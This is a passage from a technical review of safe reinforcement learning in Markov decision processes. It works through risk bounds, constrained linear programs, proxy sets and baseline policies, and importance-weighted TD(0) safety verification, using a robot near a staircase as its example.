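The usual algorithm repeats this update until the values settle. Wisniewski and Bujorianu state that it converges to the lowest risk from any non-negative starting values, provided that at least one policy is certain to end every run. This condition is too weak. If the looping robot can also wait in place, waiting forever has a risk of 0, so S* is 0. But an estimate that starts at 1 falls to 0.91, then 0.829, and converges to 0.1, because at each update waiting leaves the estimate unchanged and trying to dock brings it closer to 0.1. Starting from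 0 avoids the problem, as does the assumption of Mazumdar and colleagues that runs end under every policy.

*Safe Dynamic Programming* also gives a local test, called relative safety. A policy is q-relatively safe if, in every living state, the probability of entering U at the next step is at most q times the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. This can be checked in each state using only the next-step probabilities. If q = p/(1 − p) and runs are certain to end, relative safety ensures p-safety in every living state. The paper's lemma states the converse, although its proof gives the correct direction. The cautious policy is a counterexample to the lemma as stated. It is p-safe for p = 0.095, which corresponds to q of about 0.105, but in state 2 the ratio is 0.08/0.74, or about 0.108, which exceeds q. Relative safety therefore rules out some p-safe policies, but it is much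 simpler to calculate.

### The best p-safe policy

The safest policy is rarely the most useful one, so the next problem is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping S at most p at the initial state x₀. It is awkward to solve in terms of the policy, because the probability of a route is a product of many action probabilities. It becomes linear in terms of the occupation measure γ(x, a), the expected number of times that a run uses action a in state x. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* traces the use of linear programming for such problems to Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs. If both U and E are terminal, the program is

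maximize Σ γ(x, a) r(x, a)

subject to

- γ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every living state x and action a
- Σ_a γ(y, a) = 1[y = x₀] + Σ_{x, a} γ(x, a) P(x, a, y) for every living state y
- Σ_{x, a} γ(x, a) κ(x, a) ≤ p

Here r(x, a) is the reward, and 1[y = x₀] is 1 at the initial state and 0 elsewhere. The second constraint balances visits and arrivals, as in the evolution equation. The third limits S, written as a sum of one-step risks. Dividing γ(x, a) by the total visits to x gives the probability of choosing a there. If a state is never visited, the program doesn't determine an action for it, so the designer should choose a safe one in case the machine ever starts there.

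In the five-state example with p = 0.5, the solution is the reward-seeking policy. Both actions earn 1 in state 1. Action 1 earns 2 in state 2 and 4 in state 3, while action 2 earns 1 in either state. The policy makes an average of 0.46875 visits to state 2, where it uses action 2, and 0.625 visits to state 3, where it uses action 1. Its expected reward is therefore 1 + 0.46875 + 4 × 0.625 = 3.96875. Without the safety limit, the best policy earns 4.8 with a risk of 0.8.

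The example has eight policies that never randomize. These four have the best combinations of risk and reward:

| Action in states 1, 2, 3 | Risk from state 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 2.18 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.224 | 3.02 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.736 | 4.78 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

With a limit of 0.5, the best of these earns only 3.02 and uses less than half the limit. The optimal policy mixes the policies in the second and third rows, choosing the second with probability (0.736 − 0.5)/(0.736 − 0.224) = 0.4609375. These two policies differ only in state 1, which each run visits once, at the start, so randomizing there is the same as drawing one of the two policies for the whole run.

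Another way to find the mixture is to maximize the reward minus λ times the risk, where λ is a penalty. This problem has no separate constraint, so dynamic programming can solve it. At λ = 3.4375, the two policies tie at 2.25. A slightly higher penalty selects the safer one and a slightly lower penalty the riskier one, so mixing them never improves the penalized objective. Adding back λp gives 2.25 + 3.4375 × 0.5 = 3.96875, the same value as the linear program, so there is no duality gap.

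Wisniewski and Bujorianu state this result for a separate Lagrange multiplier in each state, but their proof moves the multipliers past the transition matrix, which is valid only if all states share the same multiplier. When the limit applies only at a single initial state, the linear program gives the result without this step.

### When the process can leave the forbidden set

In the 2026 setting, the process can leave U and carry on, so Mazumdar and colleagues need two sets of action counts, γ for before the first entry into U and β for after it. Costs depend on both, but the safety limit applies only to γ. To obtain a policy, they add γ and β for each action and divide by the total for the state. The resulting policy can break the safety limit even if the model is known exactly.

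Suppose a robot stands beside a danger zone and can choose a shortcut or a detour. The detour has a cost of 1 and always reaches the dock. The shortcut has no cost, but it leads to the dock half the time and into the zone otherwise. From the zone, the robot returns to its starting position at no cost. With p = 0.1, the policy computed by the linear program takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 before the first entry into the zone, which gives a risk of 0.1. After the first entry, the limit no longer matters, so the policy always takes the shortcut.

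The counts for the shortcut and the detour are 0.2 and 0.8 before the first entry, and 0.2 and 0 after it. The combined policy therefore takes the shortcut with probability 0.4/1.2, or one third, and its risk is about 16.7%. The program's solution is in effect a policy that depends on whether the robot has already been in the zone, but the formula adds the counts from before and after entry, which removes that dependence.

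The remedy is to keep that memory as part of the state and use the probabilities from γ before the first entry and those from β afterwards. This policy meets the limit and has an expected cost of 0.8. Without the memory, the robot's lowest expected cost within the limit is about 0.89, which it achieves by taking the shortcut with probability 0.2 every time. The problem doesn't arise in the 2024 setting because entering U ends the run. It also affects the 2026 learning algorithm, which recovers its policies from estimated transition probabilities in the same way.

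### Reach-avoid analysis of controlled systems

Control theorists had worked on closely related problems for systems that combine continuous motion, jumps and noise, as in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*. *Probabilistic regulation in stochastic hybrid systems subject to safety constraints* maximizes the probability of reaching a target before a "cemetery set", which corresponds to U. Under mild conditions, some deterministic stationary policy achieves the maximum. If every run ends, maximizing this probability is the same as finding the safest policy.

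This doesn't contradict the five-state example, where the best policy had to randomize, because the goal there was to maximize reward subject to a limit on risk. When the goal is to maximize the probability of success, there is no risk allowance to use up, so randomizing doesn't help.

For continuous states, dynamic programming would have to solve a separate problem at each of infinitely many points. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show that the two main ways around this approximate the same dynamic program, which computes the probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps. The exact recursion starts with 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere and works backwards through the steps. For a fixed policy, this is the update described above that starts from 0.

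The barrier method starts the recursion from a larger function B, which is at least 1 on the unsafe set. It uses one number, β, to bound the average rise in B in one step from anywhere in the safe region, which avoids calculating the average of B from every point at each step. (This β is unrelated to the counts in the previous example.) If η is the largest value of B among the starting states, the probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps is at most η + βN. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) likewise derives barrier certificates as bounds on the values of a dynamic program.

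The other method, finite abstraction, divides the safe region into cells. For each pair of cells, it finds the lowest and highest probabilities of moving from a point in the first cell to the second. At each step, it assumes the most dangerous combination of probabilities within these limits, so the resulting finite model never understates the risk.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the methods on a point that moves along a line. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and, at each of ten steps, receives a normally distributed push with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is safe while it stays between −1 and 1. The true probability of staying safe is about 0.99 from the worst starting position, and the methods guarantee the following:

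| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier equal to 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| Barrier given by a fourth-degree polynomial | 0.8275 |
| Abstraction with cells of width 0.1 | 0.756 |
| Abstraction with cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |

The barrier in the first row is the exact starting function of the recursion, but it gives the worst result. From the edge of the safe region, the next push sends the point outside with probability one half, so β is 0.5 and the bound on the risk after ten steps is 5. The polynomial rises gradually towards the edge, which makes β much smaller. Abstraction does worse than the polynomial with wide cells and better with narrow ones.

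Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the abstraction bound converges to the true probability as the cells shrink, if the safe region is a bounded box and the transition probabilities vary smoothly enough. They find no such guarantee for barriers in general, because a single β has to cover the whole safe region. However, small cells take a lot of computation, since a system with six state variables needs 10¹² cells if each axis is divided into 100. A barrier requires only one optimization, although that also becomes much harder with more variables.

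The certificates for Markov chains don't have this gap, because they can take a separate value in each state and S is itself a certificate. They correspond to β = 0, which is required in a p-safety problem with no maximum run length because any positive rise per step would eventually push the bound above 1. In continuous systems, it is difficult to find a function that meets this condition and is still close to S.

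A suitable function is known to exist for at least some systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that if a system meets its safety requirement with some margin, a polynomial certificate can show it. The proof covers a limited time span and assumes noise in every direction and a regular boundary around the safe region. Scalable algorithms for finding the polynomial remain future work.

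## The proxy set and the safe baseline policy

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can't use the linear program to find a p-safe policy. The learning algorithms of Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu still need a p-safe policy from the start, called the baseline policy, to collect data and to fall back on. The designer can build it without a full model, knowing only which living states border the forbidden set, one safe action in each, and a limit on how long a run lasts.

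### States on the border

The robot can fall only from the cells beside the stairs. These cells form a proxy set U', a set of living states that the process must pass through before it can enter the forbidden set U. *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* describes such states as near the forbidden set "in a probabilistic sense". In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues expressed the condition in terms of hitting times, as τ_U' < τ_U with probability one.

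Taken literally, this strict inequality rules out the cells beside the stairs as a proxy set. If the robot takes the far route and docks, it enters neither U' nor U, so both hitting times are infinite and the inequality fails. The condition makes sense if it applies only to runs that enter U. The problem doesn't arise in the five-state example, because every run from state 1 passes through state 2 or state 3, which form the proxy set.

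Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) require the condition to hold for every policy and every living starting state. If some action in a living state x can lead straight into U, a run that starts in x may enter U on its first move, so x must be in U'. (The hitting time of U' must therefore count time 0.) The set of all such states is always a proxy set, because the last living state before U is one of them. The smallest proxy set is therefore the set of living states where at least one action has a positive one-step risk.

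The 2024 definition doesn't mention the starting state, so the wrong set of states can satisfy it. Suppose the robot starts in an office with a single door onto the landing. Every run that ends in the stairwell passes through the doorway, so for these runs the doorway alone meets the condition. But every action in the doorway counts as safe, because none leads straight to the stairs, and a policy that restricts actions only there can still choose dangerous ones at the edge of the stairs. Mazumdar and colleagues evidently mean the border states, since they introduce U' as the only living states with transitions into U.

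The 2026 definition adds a second condition, that the one-step risks of all the actions in each proxy state sum to 1. Mazumdar and colleagues explain this as reaching U in a single transition with probability one. Their own example fails the condition because, in both state 2 and state 3, action 1 has a one-step risk of 0.8 and action 2 has a risk of 0, for a sum of 0.8.

The sum isn't a probability, because the process takes only one action at a time. Giving the robot a second button with the same effect as the first would change the sum. The verbal version doesn't work either, because if every action led to U with certainty, no proxy state would have a safe action. The intended condition is probably that the sum is positive, which gives the border states again. The proof that the baseline policy is safe doesn't use the condition, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

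### The risk is highest on the border

For any fixed stationary policy and any living state x,

S(x) ≤ max_{x' in U'} S(x')

If x is in U', there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let w(x') be the probability that a run from x reaches U' before the goal and that x' is the first proxy state it visits. A run can enter U only after such a visit, and by the Markov property its risk from then on is S(x'). Therefore

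S(x) = Σ_{x' in U'} w(x') S(x')

The weights add up to the probability of reaching U' before the goal, which is at most 1, so the weighted sum can't exceed the largest S(x').

The intermediate formula is often more informative than the inequality. If only 30% of the robot's runs come near the stairs and the worst border cell has a risk of 10%, the risk from the starting cell is at most 3%.

*Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* states the inequality with the maximum. When Mazumdar and colleagues cite the result in 2024, they drop the maximum and claim that S(x) is at most S(x') for every proxy state x'. The reward-seeking policy in the five-state example is a counterexample, with a risk of 0.5 from state 1, 0.16 from state 2 and 0.8 from state 3. An engineer who relied on the stronger claim and checked only state 2 would certify state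 1 at 0.16, less than a third of its true risk. The baseline policy can still be constructed the same way, because the construction limits the risk at all the proxy states.

### Returning to the border

Mazumdar and colleagues (2024, 2026) conclude that the process needs a safe policy only in the proxy states and can follow any policy elsewhere. The inequality supports this if the combined policy is p-safe at every proxy state, but it is not enough for the combined policy to copy the border choices of another p-safe policy.

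Suppose the robot is in a cell beside the stairs. Its policy there leads to a fall with probability 5% and otherwise takes it to a second cell, away from the edge. From the second cell it drives to the dock, so the risk at the border is 5%. Now suppose an exploring algorithm changes only the choice in the second cell, so that the robot goes back to the edge with probability 0.9 and docks with probability 0.1. The risk at the border becomes

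S = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × S

which gives about 34%. The robot now visits the edge 6.9 times per run on average, each time with a risk of 5%. If the algorithm sent it back until it had made ten visits, the risk would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it always sent it back, the robot would eventually fall with certainty.

The robot's actions away from the border can change how many times it visits the border, but not the risk of each visit. The baseline policy must therefore make each visit safe enough that the total risk is acceptable even in a run with the most possible visits.

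### Building the baseline policy

Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) do this with an upper bound T on the length of any run. They call an action safe in a state if its one-step risk is zero, and assume the designer knows one safe action for each proxy state. In a proxy state, the baseline policy chooses this known safe action with probability q and divides the remaining 1 − q equally among the other actions. In all other living states, it chooses at random.

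The proof uses the sum of one-step risks:

- In a proxy state, the average one-step risk is at most 1 − q. The safe action contributes nothing, and no other action can have a risk above 1.
- In any other living state, the one-step risk is zero.
- A run has at most T steps, so S(x) ≤ T(1 − q) for every living state x.

The baseline policy is therefore p-safe at every living state if

q ≥ 1 − p/T

This argument bounds the risk at each step separately, so it also holds when the actions chosen away from the border depend on the history of the run or change from one run to the next. A learning algorithm can therefore explore away from the border, as long as T remains a valid bound on the length of its runs.

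If q is 1, the risk is zero and the designer doesn't need T. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines safe policies in this stricter way. In every "safety-critical" state, a safe policy picks from the safe action set, which contains the actions that guarantee a safe next state. But a robot that never tries its other commands at the edge of the stairs learns nothing about them, and the policy under test may use them. Setting q below 1 allows a few such trials.

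The allowance can be very small. With p at 5% and runs of up to 100 steps, q has to be at least 0.9995. At that minimum, the robot departs from the safe action about once in 2,000 visits to the border. If it has four commands, it tries each of the other three about once in 6,000 visits.

### How cautious the guarantee is

For the five-state example, Mazumdar and colleagues take p = 0.5 and T = 5, which gives q = 0.9. This is the cautious policy from earlier, which assigns 0.9 to action 2, the safe action. (The 2024 text assigns it to action 1, the dangerous one, which is clearly a mistake.) The theorem guarantees a risk of at most 0.5. The actual risk is 0.0872 from state 1 and 0.0944 from the worst living state.

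The bound is loose for several reasons. No run lasts longer than three steps, and the step from state 1 carries no direct risk. The dangerous action leads to the forbidden state with probability 0.8 rather than 1. And 91% of runs from state 1 visit only one proxy state.

This caution slows learning. Solving the recursion for general q shows that the policy would be p-safe at every living state with q as low as 0.424. The algorithm could then try the dangerous action on about 58% of its visits to states 2 and 3, but under the theorem it can do so on only 10%. The designer needs the transition probabilities to calculate 0.424, and the algorithm has yet to learn them.

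A designer who doesn't know the proxy set can treat every living state as a proxy state. In the example, the baseline policy then also chooses action 2 with probability 0.9 in state 1, where neither action is dangerous. The risk from state 1 falls only slightly, from 0.0872 to 0.0826, but the algorithm tries action 1 there a tenth of the time instead of half. In simulations from 2024 and 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues find lower cumulative regret when the algorithm knows the proxy set. The benefit is plausible, but an example with only one state outside the proxy set is a small test of it.

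The proxy set has to come from the layout of the system, since we can't prove from experience that a one-step risk is zero. If the robot leaves a cell 300 times without falling, we can rule out only risks above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A floor plan is better evidence if it shows that the cell is too far from the stairs for the robot to fall in one move.

### When the safe action is imperfect

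A wheel can slip even when the robot drives away from the stairs, so an action with a one-step risk of exactly zero may not exist. In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues therefore accept an action as safe if its one-step risk is at most h. In a proxy state, the average one-step risk is then at most qh + (1 − q), which equals 1 − q(1 − h). Multiplying by T and requiring the result to be at most p gives

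q ≥ (1 − p/T)/(1 − h)

With h = 0, this is the 2024 condition. Since q can't exceed 1, h can't exceed p/T. The 2026 definition of a safe action requires only that h be below p, but a separate assumption adds the stricter limit. In the five-state example, a safe action with a risk of 5% would raise q from 0.9 to about 0.947. With a risk of 10%, the baseline policy would have to choose the safe action every time.

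This limit excludes some acceptable policies. The robot's detour along the far wall passes one risky cell, where it falls with probability 2%, so it meets a limit of 5%. But with h = 0.02, the theorem can certify it only if runs last at most two steps, because the proof allows for a 2% risk at every step.

Confirming h by experiment also takes many trials. For p = 5% and T = 100, each safe action may have a one-step risk of at most 0.05%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the robot would need about 6,000 trials without a fall in each border cell. These trials would come before any guarantee applied, so in practice h has to come from a simulator, physical analysis or a record of earlier use.

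Every proxy state must also have a safe action. If the robot is already skidding towards the stairs, it may fall whatever it does. The designer can move such a state into the forbidden set. The states that lead to it then become proxy states and need safe actions too. This change is cautious because it counts the skid as a failure even when the robot stops in time.

### How long a run can last

The weakest part of the theorem is T. As explained earlier, the 2024 assumption wrongly treats a process that ends with probability one as one that ends within a fixed number of steps. In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues make the same error when they assume that the process leaves the living and forbidden states with probability one and can reach the goal from all of them, and infer that some T_max limits the length of every run.

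In a finite MDP, a limit of this kind exists for every policy only if no state can recur before the run ends. If the robot can return to a cell, there is a policy that, for every n, has a positive probability of sending it round the same loop n times. If it can never return, a run visits each state at most once, so the number of nonterminal states is a valid limit. The five-state example has no loops, but most control problems do, including any floor on which the robot can drive north and then south.

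The theorem needs only a small repair. Instead of T, let L be an upper bound on the expected length of a run under the baseline policy, from any living state. A step at time t contributes risk only if the run is still going, and then its average one-step risk is at most 1 − q(1 − h). Adding over all steps gives

S(x) ≤ [1 − q(1 − h)] × Σ_t P(τ > t) = [1 − q(1 − h)] × E[τ]

because the probabilities that the run is still going at times 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to its expected length. The baseline policy is therefore p-safe if q ≥ (1 − p/L)/(1 − h). This is the same formula with L in place of T, and it is never more restrictive, because an average length can't exceed a maximum length.

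The earlier robot that keeps trying to dock has a 10% chance of ending its run at each attempt, so no finite T exists, but the expected run length is 10 steps. It always chooses the same action, which has a 1% risk, so q = 1 and h = 0.01. The new bound then equals the true risk of 10%.

The expected length depends on q and on what the policy does away from the border, so the designer should choose an L that bounds the expected length for every policy the algorithm might run. Under the 2026 assumptions, a finite L always exists because some deterministic policy attains the longest expected length in a finite MDP, and the assumptions require runs under every deterministic policy to end with probability one.

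Finding a value for L still takes some knowledge of the system. One sufficient condition is that, from every living state and under every policy, the run ends within the next m steps with probability at least δ. The expected number of m-step blocks is then at most 1/δ, so L = m/δ is valid. For the docking robot, m = 1 and δ = 0.1 give L = 10.

The designer can do better still by counting only visits to proxy states, since the other steps carry no direct risk. If N is an upper bound on the expected number of these visits, it can replace L in the formula. In the five-state example, with p = 0.5 and a perfectly safe action, the choice of bound makes a large difference to how much exploration the baseline policy can do:

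| What the designer knows | Lowest q | Highest share of dangerous actions in states 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs last at most 5 steps | 0.9 | 10% |
| Runs last at most 3 steps | 0.833 | 16.7% |
| Runs last at most 2.18 steps on average | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| Runs visit proxy states at most 1.2 times on average | 0.583 | 41.7% |
| All transition probabilities | 0.424 | 57.6% |

The averages in the third and fourth rows hold for every policy and every living starting state. They depend on the transition probabilities from living states to each other and to the goal, so a designer without a model would have to use rougher, conservative estimates.

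## Learning the safety function by temporal differences

A baseline policy lets the robot collect data at limited risk, but the designer usually wants to evaluate another policy, perhaps a faster one that drives closer to the stairs. The verification algorithms of Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu estimate the safety function of this policy under test while the baseline policy controls the robot at the border. They use TD(0), corrected for the difference between the two policies' action probabilities.

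### From known risks to observed accidents

Wisniewski and Bujorianu compute the safety function by repeating an update that averages over all possible moves, which requires a model. TD(0) uses one observed move instead, so it needs no model of the transitions between living states, but the recursion also contains the one-step risk κ(x, a).

According to *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, the method in the 2023 conference paper requires known transition probabilities from the proxy states to the forbidden set. This is a strong assumption, but it makes learning much easier. If a command at the edge of the stairs has a known risk of 2%, an algorithm can add 0.02 to its estimate each time the robot uses the command, whether or not the robot falls. The algorithm then only has to learn how the robot moves around the landing. But the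 owner is least likely to know the risks at the border, because measuring them requires accidents.

The later paper replaces κ with the observable cost c introduced earlier, which is 1 if a move leads into U and 0 otherwise. The average of c over many uses of action a in state x approaches κ(x, a), so the algorithm needs no transition probabilities.

The signal has to be reliable. If the robot's sensors miss one fall in ten and record it as a normal end to the run, the average signal is 0.9κ. Because the safety function is a sum of one-step risks, every estimate converges to a value 10% too low.

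### The algorithm

Write π for the policy under test, b for the baseline policy and Ŝ for the current estimate of π's safety function. The algorithm keeps one value of Ŝ for each living state and fixes Ŝ at 0 on both U and E, so that only the signal counts an entry into U. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Start an episode in a living state drawn at random.
2. If the current state x is outside the proxy set, choose an action from π. If x is in the proxy set, choose an action from b.
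3. Observe the next state y and the signal c.
4. If x is outside the proxy set, update the estimate by plain TD(0): Ŝ(x) ← Ŝ(x) + α[c + Ŝ(y) − Ŝ(x)].
5. If x is in the proxy set, multiply the correction by the importance ratio ρ = π(a | x)/b(a | x): Ŝ(x) ← Ŝ(x) + αρ[c + Ŝ(y) − Ŝ(x)].
6. Continue from y until the process reaches U or E, then start another episode.

The step size α sets how far one observation moves the estimate. In step 4, c is always 0 because no action taken from a state outside the proxy set can lead directly into U. The estimates for these states therefore reflect the risk of reaching U only through the estimates of their neighbours.

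The robot therefore follows π away from the border and b on it. The safety function of this mixed policy may differ from those of both π and b. The designer supplies both policies, so the algorithm can calculate the importance ratio from their action probabilities, without a model of the floor or the wheels.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the policy under test in the five-state example chooses each action with probability 0.5 in every state. The recursion gives its true safety function as 0.42 in state 1, 0.44 in state 2 and 0.4 in state 3. The baseline policy chooses the dangerous action 1 with probability 0.1 in states 2 and 3, so the importance ratio in these states is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for action 1 and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for action 2.

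Partway through learning, suppose Ŝ(2) is 0.3, Ŝ(3) is 0.2 and α is 0.1. The process is in state 2, and four things can happen next:

| Action and next state | Probability under the baseline | Unweighted error | Ratio | New Ŝ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, to forbidden state 4 | 0.08 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Action 1, to goal | 0.02 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Action 2, to state 3 | 0.18 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.56 | 0.294 |
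| Action 2, to goal | 0.72 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.56 | 0.283 |

In nine cases out of ten, the process takes the safe action and the estimate falls slightly. An accident is rare but more than doubles the estimate. On average, the estimate rises by 0.012. The average change would be the same if the policy under test chose the actions. Given the current value for state 3, that policy's risk in state 2 would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.42, and a tenth of the gap between 0.42 and the current estimate of 0.3 is 0.012.

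Without the ratio, the estimate would fall by 0.0184 on average and move toward the safety function of the policy that collects the data, here the cautious policy from earlier. The risks under the cautious policy are about a fifth of those under the policy being tested.

After an accident, the estimates for earlier states adjust slowly. If the run began in state 1 with Ŝ(1) at 0.25, the move to state 2 raised that estimate by only 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.005. The fall that followed changed only the estimate for state 2. It affects Ŝ(1) only when a later run passes from state 1 to state 2.

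### Why the correction points the right way

A fixed point is a set of estimates from which the average correction is zero in every state. To show that the algorithm has the right one, take a proxy state x and average the weighted correction over the actions of the baseline policy and the moves that follow:

Σ_a b(a | x) × [π(a | x)/b(a | x)] × [κ(x, a) + Σ_{y in H} P(x, a, y) Ŝ(y) − Ŝ(x)]

The baseline probabilities cancel. Since the probabilities under π add up to 1, what remains is

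Σ_a π(a | x) [κ(x, a) + Σ_{y in H} P(x, a, y) Ŝ(y)] − Ŝ(x)

This is zero exactly when Ŝ satisfies the recursion for π at x. Outside the proxy set, the actions already come from π, so the average correction has the same form without a ratio. The estimates are therefore at a fixed point if and only if they satisfy the recursion for π at every living state. If every run under π is certain to end, the recursion's only solution is the safety function of π.

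The cancellation requires coverage, meaning that b(a | x) is positive wherever π(a | x) is. If the baseline policy never took action 1 in states 2 and 3, no accident would occur and the ratio for action 2 would be 0.5. The estimates would settle at 0 in all three states, although the policy under test has a risk of at least 0.4 in each. Baseline policies avoid dangerous actions, and the absence of those actions from the data makes the policy under test look safer than it is.

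One ratio is enough, even if the robot visits the border several times in a run and follows the baseline policy at each visit, because each TD(0) update uses only one transition. The correction at x depends on the action in x, and Ŝ(y) estimates the risk from y onward under π, so it doesn't matter that the baseline policy may choose the next action. The baseline policy also changes how often the process visits each state, but when each state has a separate value, this affects only how quickly the values improve.

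Estimating the risk under π from the fraction of whole runs that end in U would be much harder, because the algorithm would have to weight each run by the product of the ratios of all the actions taken at the border. If each dangerous action had a ratio of 5, a run with six of them would have a weight of 15,625 and could outweigh thousands of ordinary runs.

Restricting the baseline policy to the proxy set also means that updates at other states need no weights. If the designer treated every living state as a proxy state, the algorithm would still have the right fixed point, as long as it weighted every update.

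Other researchers now use such estimates to choose actions as well as to judge a finished policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses TD learning to estimate the safety of options, which are courses of action that last several steps. Its safety recursion also has a unique fixed point under mild assumptions. The estimates can be stored in a table or a neural network, and either trained beforehand or updated while the policy learns. In its experiments, training was considerably safer than with the baseline methods, for comparable reward. An error in such an estimate affects what the system does next, rather than whether someone approves the policy, as it would in verification.

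### How caution adds noise

The ratio gives the correct average correction, but it makes individual corrections vary widely. In state 3 of the example, suppose the estimate has reached its true value of 0.4. If the policy under test controlled the process, the correction before multiplying by the step size would be 0.6 after an accident and −0.4 otherwise, with a variance of 0.24. Under the baseline policy with weighting, the correction is 3 after an accident, −2 when the dangerous action turns out well and −0.22 after the safe action. The average is zero in both cases, but weighting raises the variance to 0.84.

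The variance grows quickly as the baseline becomes more cautious:

| How often the baseline takes the dangerous action | Variance of the weighted correction | Visits needed, relative to running the policy under test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 2.04 | 8.5 |
| 0.05% | 160 | 667 |

The last row is the earlier case of a 5% limit on risk and runs of up to 100 steps, where the baseline may depart from the safe action only once in 2,000 visits. The algorithm would then need hundreds of times as many visits to state 3 for the same precision. Accidents per visit fall by a larger factor, 1,000, so caution still reduces total accidents in that state, but learning takes far longer.

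The position of the ratio in the formula also affects the variance. Multiplying only c + Ŝ(y) by the ratio, and not the subtracted Ŝ(x), would leave the fixed point unchanged, because the average ratio is 1. But with the 10% baseline, it would raise the variance in state 3 from 0.84 to 1.84, because the ratio would multiply the full outcome instead of its difference from the current estimate.

Large ratios can also push an estimate outside the range 0 to 1. With a ratio of 5, any α above 0.2 moves the estimate past the observed value. In the worked update, α = 0.3 would have raised Ŝ(2) from 0.3 to 1.35 after a single accident. This doesn't prevent convergence if the step sizes shrink as they should, but an operator who checked the estimate then would learn little.

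### What convergence requires

*Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* bases its convergence argument on work by Tsitsiklis (1994) on algorithms that update one state at a time and by Precup and colleagues (2000) on off-policy evaluation. For the estimates to converge, runs must end, every living state must be visited infinitely often, the step sizes must be suitable, and every action that π might take must have a positive baseline probability.

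Runs must be certain to end under the baseline policy, which controls the robot, or the next episode might never start. They must also be certain to end under π, the policy being evaluated, even though the robot may never follow π for a whole run. Suppose π waits forever in a border cell x, while the baseline sometimes drives from x to the dock. When the robot waits, the correction is Ŝ(x) − Ŝ(x) = 0, and when it drives, the ratio is zero because π never drives from x. The estimate for x therefore never changes, so a starting value of 0.3 stays at 0.3 although the true risk is 0.

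If runs do end under π, each application of the recursion shrinks the errors relative to the expected length of the run. Let W(x) be the expected number of steps until a run from x ends under π, and suppose the error in each state x is at most e × W(x). After one application, the new error at x is an average of the old errors in the next states, because the one-step risks cancel. The expected number of steps left after the first move is W(x) − 1, so the new error is at most e × (W(x) − 1). The largest error relative to W is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − 1/W_max, where W_max is the largest value of W. With the uniform policy in the five-state example, W_max is 2.05 and this factor is about 0.51. For the docking robot, which needs ten attempts on average, it is 0.9.

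Starting each run in a random state ensures that every living state is visited infinitely often, provided each has a positive probability of being chosen. This takes no extra effort in a simulator, but on the landing someone would have to carry the robot to a new cell before each run, and some of those cells are beside the stairs. If the robot's normal route takes it through every cell often enough, it can start from its usual place.

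The step sizes in each state must have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can reach the true value from any starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually averages out. Setting the step size α to 1/n at the nth visit to a state meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second condition, so the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value.

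Steps that shrink too quickly are a more serious problem. Suppose α is 1/(n + 1)² at the nth visit. These steps add up to about 0.64, too little to remove the influence of the starting value. In state 3 of the example, each update leaves on average a fraction 1 − α of the previous error, and the product of all these fractions is exactly one half. If the estimate starts at 0, its average approaches 0.2, half the true risk of 0.4, however many episodes the algorithm runs. Starting at 1 would instead overestimate the risk, which is the more cautious error.

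Even a rule that meets both conditions can be slow. Nine in ten of the docking robot's attempts leave it in the same cell, where the update compares the estimate with itself and corrects nothing. With α = 1/n, the average error shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many moves. If the true risk is 10% and the estimate starts at 0, the average estimate would still be about 8.1% after ten million moves. With α = 10/(n + 10), which also meets both conditions, the average error after the same number of moves would be a millionth of its original size. The theory guarantees the same limit in both cases but does not bound the error after a finite number of moves.

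### The twelve-state experiment

*Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* tests the algorithm on a simulated MDP with twelve states, eight of which are living. Six of the living states belong to the proxy set, so plain TD(0) applies only in the other two. The limit p is 0.1. The policy under test chooses uniformly between two actions, while the baseline chooses them with probabilities 0.96 and 0.04. The rarer action therefore has an importance ratio of 12.5, so a step size above 0.08 would move an estimate past the observed value.

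If the favoured action has no one-step risk, the visit-counting bound from the previous section guarantees that this baseline is p-safe when runs visit the proxy set at most 2.5 times on average. Three quarters of the living states are in the proxy set, so the guarantee covers only fairly short runs, although the actual risk can be much lower than the bound.

After 10⁷ episodes, the estimates for the policy under test are within about 0.006 of the true values. This is good evidence that the weighting works, because the algorithm never runs that policy in the proxy states. However, this is a lot of data for estimating eight values. A robot that completed one run a minute, day and night, would need 19 years to collect it.

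The results are much worse for the behaviour policy, which controls the process. Some estimates fall short of the true risk by up to half. In state 6, the estimate is 0.0155 and the true value is given as 0.0314. Both are below the limit of 0.1, so the error doesn't change the verdict here. But with the same proportional error, an operator would accept a behaviour policy whose true risk was 19%.

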